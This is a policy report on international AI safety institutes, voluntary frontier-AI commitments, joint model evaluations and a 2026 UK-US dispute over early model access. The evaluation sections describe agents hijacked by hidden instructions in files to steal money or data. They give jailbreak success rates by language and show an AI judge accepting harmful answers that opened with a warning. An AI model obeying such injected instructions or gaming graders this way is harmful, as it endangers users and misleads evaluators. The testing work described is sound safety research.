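Britain, France and India each announced their institutes around the time of their summits. France announced INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris meeting. INESIA brings together four existing bodies without creating a new legal one: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a unit of data scientists that supports digital regulators. The prime minister's national security office and the economy ministry's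 business directorate steer the work together.

France staffed its AI safety institute, INESIA, from existing bodies such as LNE, which was already testing AI systems. This provided experienced testers quickly and cheaply, but they still work for employers with other priorities. INESIA has no power to punish developers. However, because France is subject to the EU AI Act, it can take concerns about a model to the AI Office in Brussels, which has legal powers.

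India announced its safety institute in the same week as France, a year before hosting a summit. The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, with the IT ministry's national AI programme as the hub and universities and other partners as the spokes, working on particular subjects such as detecting deepfakes or reducing bias. India wants this research to reflect its languages and social conditions, which American testers are unlikely to know well.

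The design suits a large country with many technical universities, but it seems less suited to testing an unreleased frontier model, because the developer would have to share its most valuable secret with several campuses instead of one secure team. India has no frontier AI law either, and the government's 2025 guidelines relied on existing laws and voluntary measures. For now, the institute would probably find it easier to publish research than to get early access to models.

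### Sixteen companies and a deadline

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists additions as late as 7 February 2025. Signatories came from America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. In *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the law firm Freshfields called it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies took part.

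The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before deployment. They would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain what they would do if a model reached it. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below that point, according to the commitments quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, they would assign staff and resources to this work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explained that each company had to publish a safety framework covering these commitments by the Paris summit.

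Voluntary promises are rarely this easy to check. This one had named signatories, a required document and a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, graded the original 16 companies just after the deadline. Six had publicly met every part of the commitment and ten had not, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus, and six of the 16 got an F.

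Some companies, including Meta and xAI, published something by the deadline without meeting every part of the commitment. xAI's document was only a draft. xAI then missed its own date for the final version, which it released in August 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 signatories with a published framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six more had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. All six were publicly missing from METR's list in March 2025 and were still missing at the end of the year.

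The commitments set no penalty, so companies that broke them risked only bad publicity. Bad publicity does not seem to have hurt Mistral much. In November 2026 the French company signed a new set of safety promises at a meeting hosted by the French president.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, so nine companies wrote their first one afterwards. Several of them might never have done so without a public deadline. But a framework is useful only if it restricts what the company can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. The commitments were so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

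Stelling and colleagues also observed that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into legal reporting requirements. This may turn out to be the Seoul summit's main achievement. Companies had already agreed on roughly what a safety document should contain, so lawmakers did not have to invent one.

Those laws seem to have had some effect before their deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines drew near. All five already had a framework, however, so their updates are little evidence of whether law would influence the companies that had ignored the first deadline. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, still found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits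 or a clear statement of who decides. It urged Anthropic to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its framework.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the same index as evidence of a broader retreat. Four of the nine companies assessed, including Mistral, did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever a competitor gets ahead, and it will probably most want to do so when the framework matters.

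### A report that outlasted the summits

Governments at Bletchley also asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a review of the science of frontier AI. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before that year's summit.

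About 100 experts contribute to the report. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies comments on the drafts, but the writers keep control of the content. Britain's institute provides the secretariat. The report describes the evidence and does not recommend particular policies, which makes it easier for governments with different views on regulation to support it.

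The International AI Safety Report has lasted while the summit declarations have changed with each host. It isn't binding, but a minister who wants to dismiss a risk now has to disagree with a document that dozens of governments helped to review. Britain gained that influence by providing a small office and some expert time.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron held another meeting, outside the regular summit series, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as the first signatories, and the call remained open to others. By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands on the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*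 (2026). Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the first list, did not appear on the second.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call, but Google, Meta and China did not. The United States did not sign either, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

The text goes further than the Seoul commitments in some respects. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public collection of tests and results. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also want faster warnings about serious incidents. Such warnings would have helped anyone outside the British institute when it had a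 testing accident that July.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. Companies that already allow outside testing therefore need not change anything, and others can argue that testing is inappropriate. The Call also sets no shared limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak.

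Its strongest clause commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In France the clause can refer to the EU AI Act, but in Britain, Parliament has set no such standards for frontier models, so a developer can promise to comply without changing what it does.

### Britain's G20 plans

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Andy Burnham wants them to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on the four principles he set out to MPs.

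The AI Security Institute is central to the plan. It is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham has also offered the institute's help to other governments and independent model evaluations to companies. The announcement mentions £500 million in the Budget, but that has to cover cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing.

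Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although MPs are pressing for stronger oversight at home. A global deal will be difficult because the White House opposes global governance of AI, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) noted.

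### Does a host need a law of its own?

Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly and have independent experts check their work, but British law does not require frontier developers to do either. Any government that dislikes the proposal can ask why it should accept rules that Britain has not adopted itself.

He answers that Britain has other qualifications. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he called the country a potential "honest broker", citing its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the institute's expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly argue that the institute belongs to neither of the AI superpowers and can speak with authority on highly technical subjects.

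Having a binding AI law does not seem to have helped summit hosts collect signatures. Britain had no frontier AI law in 2023, yet China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration. France was covered by the EU AI Act in 2025, but the United States and Britain did not sign at its summit. India had no such law and collected the most signatures of any host. What the text asked of signatories and who was in the White House seem to have mattered more than the host's own legislation.

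Getting companies to sign a commitment is easier than getting them to keep it, though. The Seoul summit had well-informed hosts, a clear text and a deadline, but well after the deadline eight of the 20 companies had still not published a proper framework. Neither Britain nor South Korea had a law it could use against them. A host that has already made incident reporting compulsory can show that the rule works, tell others what it costs and enforce it against any company that wants to do business there. Britain cannot yet do this for frontier AI.

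Its claim to neutrality is also weaker than Burnham suggests. The institute depends on American companies for most of the models it tests, and it lost early access to new ones for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House intervened. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the institute is independent of Washington. There is a practical case for waiting to legislate, since the main developers are American and Chinese and a British law would reach them mainly through their business in Britain. But waiting leaves the institute dependent on American goodwill while the negotiations continue.

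Expertise is the more convincing qualification, because other governments can check it. Foreign testers already use the institute's software, and any country can examine the standards it proposes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to work on verification, the technical ways to confirm that a developer or a state is keeping an agreement. If that research succeeds, the parties to a deal would not need to trust the host much. They would still need domestic laws that let inspectors in, and Britain has until 27 November 2027 to pass such a law before it asks the rest of the G20 to do the same.

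## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

Safety institutes in nine countries and the European Union compare their methods and run tests together through an international network. Governments promised this cooperation in a statement of intent at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, and the institutes launched the network in San Francisco that November. The network's mission statement lists its founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The launch also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*).

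The network still had the same ten members when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). CFG noted that Germany and Italy had joined the 2024 agreement, but neither has its own seat. The EU's member is the AI Office, whose legal powers do not extend to the rest of the network.

Members describe themselves as technical organisations. They publish test results and guidance, which no government or company has to follow. Britain has coordinated the network since December 2025. It helps shape the work but has no authority over the other members.

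### The name without "safety"

In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Accounts differ on the exact date because the confirmation and the announcements came on different days. Members confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego in the first week of December. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the British institute's statement to 8 December. The UK government published the official press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, on 9 December.

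The government said the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and would help the science of evaluation keep pace with the technology. It did not mention that Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year. That was probably part of the reason for the change, since the old name no longer matched the names of two of the most important members.

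The work changed little under the new name. The joint tests had been about how to measure models from the start, and the first report stated that it did not aim to produce new safety findings. The new name is arguably more accurate, and it also implies a smaller commitment, because a network can measure a danger well without anyone having to reduce it.

### The first exercise: one model, three laboratories

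In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used benchmarks, standard sets of questions with fixed scoring rules. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight solved examples before each question and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the final American and British scores were 96.4% and 94.8%.

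The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how long the model was allowed to write and in how the software picked out its final answer. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%. More than half of the mistakes first attributed to the model had therefore come from the test.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain and Singapore gave basic instructions. The American team gave detailed ones, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt. The model's F1 score was 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. F1 combines the share of the model's answer that was correct with the share of the correct answer that it included. The British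 and American margins of error were under half a point, so chance cannot explain the gap between their scores.

The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### The second exercise: ten languages

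Members presented the next exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain also took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

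The English question set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Members translated it to produce more than 6,000 prompts, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model, the "judge", then marked each answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language marked the same answers by hand.

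Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japan's runs, attacks that tried to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English.

The judge was less reliable than these averages suggest. Its labels differed from the human reviewers' labels 18.9% of the time in Japanese and 15.0% of the time in Telugu. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the humans marked 81 as unacceptable. The judge marked only 41, all of them among those 81, so it missed about half of the bad answers. Often the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

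The judge also made stranger errors. A model was asked in French to keep the password "Delta012" secret, and replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge decided that the model had kept the secret. In another case, the judge accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who used illegal ammunition, but rejected a similar Farsi ballad whose hero had an Afghan name.

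Korea's four human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. Canada's Cantonese reviewer found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, although the same request could be unlawful in another member's territory.

In a separate cybersecurity strand led by Britain, testers ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates for this strand. It records that the United States contributed comments and analysis, and it warns readers not to treat any of the results as a judgment on whether a model is unsafe or fit for release.

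### The third exercise: agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, and the network published its first account of the exercise in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details and calls it the network's largest exercise up to that point. Nine members took part, all except the United States.

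Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. Two agents each got 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email or a bank account. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data. A third group was innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

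The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent passed a criminal task by refusing it outright, and an innocent one by finishing it safely or asking a sensible question. An agent that could not work its tools therefore failed too, which happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. The pass rate counts both dangerous and incompetent behaviour as failures, and the French team concluded that a single overall figure was extremely difficult to interpret.

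An agent could also score well on safety because it was incompetent. Canada's reviewers found that the agents were harder to hijack in Farsi, apparently because they were worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. In Kiswahili, the larger agent passed all 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, compared with 31% of them in English, so the Kiswahili score alone would be misleading.

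Translation caused further problems. Sometimes a name was changed in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, so the tool failed. The two AI judges also did worse than the judge in the previous exercise, disagreeing with humans on 15–36% and 23–41% of tasks, depending on the language. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand with Australia and the EU AI Office. They gave two open models ten attempts each at the Cybench tasks and at 79 easier tasks from the InterCode benchmark, then changed one setting at a time. With the same settings for both, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of its InterCode attempts and 10.5% of its Cybench attempts, compared with 56.5% and 8.2% for the other. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference.

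Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. One task's instructions gave a file name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

The report's detailed analysis shows that Model E got worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F barely changed. The summary of findings swaps the two models, so a tester who read only the summary would worry about the wrong one.

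### One model, two verdicts

All of this would matter far more if a law depended on the scores than if the institutes were only comparing results. The table applies hypothetical legal limits to real results from the exercises.

| What differed | First result | Second result | Imaginary rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt (reading test, Llama 3.1) | 73.3 in Britain | 82.7 in the United States | Extra safeguards above 80 | Only the United States requires them |
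| The grader (400 Japanese answers) | 10% unacceptable, by AI judge | 20% unacceptable, by human reviewers | No more than 15% | The judge passes the model and the humans fail it |
| Length limits and answer-reading (mathematics test, Llama 3.1) | 89.9% in Singapore, before repair | 96.2% in Singapore, after repair | At least 95% | The model fails, then passes without having changed |

A developer facing several such regulators would prefer the one whose method gave the most favorable result. It could also challenge an unwelcome result in court by citing a lower score from another regulator.

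The right score depends on the purpose of the test. If the worry is that a criminal will misuse a model, testers should push for the highest score they can get, because a determined criminal will also work on the prompt. Testers call pushing for the highest score capability elicitation. If the question is how well the model serves an ordinary user, a basic prompt may be more realistic.

Agreeing on one method also makes shared errors harder to detect. The teams found the fault in Singapore's mathematics test because three laboratories had worked separately and got different answers. If all three had started with the same faulty software, they would have agreed on the wrong score. The later exercises relied more on common tools and on one institute to run most of the tests, which saved time but made it less likely that such errors would be caught.

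In July 2026 the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, used its experience to write guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside testers whom businesses and governments may hire (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance covers choosing a benchmark, recording settings and scoring rules, elicitation, and keeping logs so that others can find mistakes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents it as help for organisations that want to compare models at scale. UK AISI said the members would focus next on agents, where the third exercise had shown the methods to be weakest.

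### Singapore

Singapore has taken part in every exercise and led the largest part of two. In 2024 its government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its safety institute. Britain's and America's testers, by contrast, work inside government. A university can recruit researchers easily and publish freely, but it is probably less suited to classified work on weapons.

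The centre started in June 2022 with a grant of S$50 million, then about US$37 million. In 2024, CFG could not establish how much of the grant was left. CFG also noted that the centre has a wider job than most safety institutes and must balance safety against promoting innovation and AI use.

Singapore relies on voluntary testing. Its AI Verify framework lets companies check their own systems against agreed principles. The AI Verify Foundation offers Moonshot, the free testing software that Singapore used in the joint exercises. Singapore's institute has argued for testing whole products as well as the models inside them, because a bank's chatbot may behave differently from the model it was built on.

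This approach has given Singapore influence over testing methods without any power over developers. The multilingual tests used models that anyone could download, so Singapore did not need early access from developers. Its record therefore provides little evidence about whether a voluntary institute can get an unreleased model from a reluctant company.

### China outside the network

China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is not a member of the network. It made its international debut in Paris in February 2025. It is more a coalition than a single testing institute, because it brings together existing universities, laboratories and state-backed research bodies.

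Members can still test Chinese open-weight models without China's help, as Britain's institute did in 2026, but they have no similar way to examine a Chinese model before its release. Chinese testers also don't take part in the joint exercises, where the institutes learn about each other's mistakes. If a future agreement between Washington and Beijing depended on test results, the two sides would first have to settle the kind of disagreement over prompts and graders that took three friendly institutes weeks to resolve.

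### What a member's finding is worth elsewhere

Members of the network can learn from one another's findings but are not bound by them. If Japan's institute discovered that a model became dangerous when addressed in Japanese, Canada's could repeat the test within days using the same software. But Canada would not have to accept the result, and the developer would have no duty to respond to either institute. Nothing in the published exercises suggests that any developer changed a model as a result.

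The joint reports also make it hard to hold a developer to account. The second names the two models but hides which scored what, and the third does not name its models at all. That may make members more willing to take part, and it suits research on methods. It does not help a buyer who wants to know which model leaks bank details. Canada's institute has argued for openness about methods, while keeping back details that could help attackers, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

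The United States, a large member, lost interest in the network's joint tests. It hosted the launch and helped lead the first exercise, commented on the second, and was absent from the third, which was published a month after the US institute lost "safety" from its name and took on a new mission. It had no obligation to keep taking part.

The network still managed to run a bigger joint exercise than before, with nine members taking part. They used some American code, because the US institute had published its own version of Cybench for anyone to use. The United States also remained partly involved. The 2026 guidance builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency, and NIST announced an earlier list of agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

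Methods are easy to share once someone has published them, so this part of the network's work can continue without a particular member. But each institute negotiates its own access to unreleased models, mostly with American companies, and members outside the United States cannot replace that access if the US government objects.

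## Autumn 2026: Washington asks companies to hold models back from British testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and went only to vetted users. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Mythos models, but Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

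### How the dispute unfolded

Since the summer, the American government had been deciding who could use the most capable models. In June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive, and Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

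*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 fits that pattern. The company offered the model only to American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to reach more partners in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible".

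In the same week, the British institute tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and rated its hacking ability "critical". By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic's model was missing from the institute's tests. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that some people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

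On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes the story to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September.

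The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access.

### Seventeen days, or forty

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the two newspaper reports, from 24 September to 11 October. It does not measure how long the testers went without a model.

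Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report of 11 October, without having given it to the British institute. The delay was longer than 40 days, because testing should have started before the release. METR, the non-profit evaluator, had access for ten business days before launch, so Anthropic must have given it access by 18 August. If the institute would normally have started at about the same time, it had been waiting for nearly eight weeks by 11 October.

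The date of the White House request is not public. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House acted in September, prompting Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had already restricted the model by September 1. Either the White House made its request earlier than Butcher thought, or Anthropic held the model back under some earlier understanding. Anthropic's launch announcement mentions coordinating with the government, which suggests that officials were involved from the start.

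The end date is also uncertain, because the October reports describe permission to share models but do not identify any model that the institute then received.

### What each side said

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared their models with partners. The official said the companies should wait "because they're American companies" and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

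The request makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and a government will want to repair its own systems first. It is less clear why British testers had to wait. The institute is part of an allied government, and giving it a model for testing is very different from releasing the model to the public. Each extra copy or account adds a risk of theft or leaks, but Anthropic was already giving Mythos 5.1 to a range of American organisations.

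A policy of testing in America first also need not shut Britain out. The British institute tested Astra around the time of its release, so if the policy covered every new model, the American review must have finished early enough to leave time for the British one. The harm to British testing therefore depends on how long the American tests take and how long before launch they begin.

Neither company would comment when reporters asked about the request, and the White House did not respond, Stan wrote. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

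Their silence makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic was a willing participant. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments that month to "pace the frontier", which seems inconsistent with trying to avoid government testers. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, but the evidence points more towards protectionism, or at least caution, in the White House.

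### What the testers missed

Mythos 5.1 is the only clear case of a missed test, and it was an important one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall hacking skills of any model the company had released. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The British institute had been running the same simulated attacks on successive Mythos models, so it could have checked how much the new one had improved.

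British staff could still have tried Fable 5.1, since the two versions are the same model with different safeguards. That would have helped them test the safeguards. They would have learned much less about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, because Fable 5.1 blocks many requests about hacking and biology. It will still look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user.

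METR's work did not fill the gap. METR (2026) examined whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. American government testers may have looked more closely at the model's hacking skills, but British ministers would not have learned the results unless Washington shared them.

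There is less evidence about the models launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Neither company answered his request for confirmation. All three models were already out when Politico's story appeared, so if the institute had not already tested them, it had lost its chance to find problems before release, though it could still test the public versions.

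### How access came back

The Telegraph credited Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States and pointed to a recent summit, held under King Charles's name, that brought together ministers and technology executives. According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph story, the deal covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request.

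Neither government has published the terms, so it is not known whether American testers still go first, how long before release the British institute will get a model, or whether it can switch off the filters. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as letting developers share models without coming into conflict with the administration. By that account, Washington withdrew an objection, and companies can still refuse to share their models.

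Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But he was unusually frank for a minister announcing a success that day, adding that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The developers' home government can also interrupt voluntary access, as became clear in September. Six days before Politico's report appeared, Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, called the arrangement a "system of patronage" that depended on the American companies and, officials suspected, the US government.

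The institute had OpenAI's model in the same week that it lacked Anthropic's, and Anthropic said it wanted to widen access, so the developers did not appear to have turned against the institute. The voluntary system recovered within weeks, without a new British law, because a minister could lobby the White House. A smaller country with less influence in Washington might have waited much longer.

### What a British law could reach

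Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give the institute the power to demand models. Whether such a law would have prevented the dispute depends on where the model is, who can buy it, and how firmly Washington objects.

Suppose Parliament had banned anyone from selling a frontier model in Britain without first giving the institute four weeks of access to it with the filters off.

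The rule works well when a company wants to sell its model in Britain, because the company needs Britain's permission to sell to customers there. If it refuses to hand over the model, a regulator can fine its British business or block the sale. The company might still launch late in Britain, or not at all, but it could not sell there without the test.

Parliament can pass a law about conduct anywhere in the world, but it would be hard to enforce one against an unreleased model that is on a server in the United States and has no British customers. American courts do not normally collect another country's fines, so a British regulator would have to act against the company's staff, offices, money or other sales in Britain. A British subsidiary may have no control over the model. The law would also need to make developers report new models, because the institute cannot demand a model that it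 does not know exists.

Parliament could pass a tougher rule requiring any company that sells anything in Britain to give the institute access to every frontier model it trains. The rule would also cover unreleased models, but some companies might give up their British business rather than comply. That would be harder for Google DeepMind than for most, because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London.

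Mythos 5.1 falls between the two cases. Anthropic offered it only to American organisations, so a rule about sales in Britain would not have covered it. But Fable 5.1, which was on general release, was the same underlying model with extra safeguards. If the law defined a "model" as the underlying system, selling Fable 5.1 in Britain would have obliged Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 as well. If it defined each version as a separate model, Anthropic could have sold Fable 5.1 after having only that version tested, and kept Mythos 5.1 in America.

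### When two governments disagree

A British law requiring companies to submit models for testing would have mattered most against a request like the White House's in September. A company with no legal duty to Britain has little reason to annoy its own government. Under such a law, the company could tell the White House that it had to submit its models or lose British sales.

An American order would be much harder to resist. Breaking export controls can be a crime in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and most of their leaders. The June precedent is discouraging for Britain, since Anthropic withdrew its models after an order and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after only a request. The government's early-access scheme was formally voluntary, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* observes that cooperation did not seem very voluntary in practice.

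The table gives the likely outcomes under the four-week rule.

| | Washington does not object | Washington asks the company to wait | Washington orders the company to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model intended for sale in Britain | The company submits it or gives up British sales | The company has a legal reason to refuse the request, but may delay its British launch instead | The company obeys Washington and delays its British launch |
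| Unreleased model in the United States, not for sale in Britain | The company may submit it voluntarily | The company probably waits | The company waits |

Even in the top right-hand case, the company would not have to break either country's law. It could obey Washington by withholding the model from the institute and obey London by not selling it in Britain. Much of the harm would fall on British customers. If Washington had ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable 5.1 from the institute and lifted the order on 11 October, the four weeks of British testing would have ended on 8 November, more than two months after the American launch. British companies hoping to use the model to find flaws in their own software would have had to wait while their American competitors used it.

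The law would therefore guarantee that British testers saw a model before British customers did, but not before the rest of the world did. Ministers would also face pressure to waive the rule whenever a popular model was late.

Still, a statute would make it harder for Washington to interfere quietly. To be sure of stopping a company from complying with British law, the White House would probably need a formal order with a legal basis. The company could challenge that order in court, and British ministers could protest it openly. In September 2026 the White House only had to ask, and the public learned of the request because two people told Politico about it.

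## Britain's debate over a frontier AI law

Before the July 2024 general election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment that month in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws ministers plan to introduce. In October 2026 Rough told MPs that the government had still not introduced such a law.

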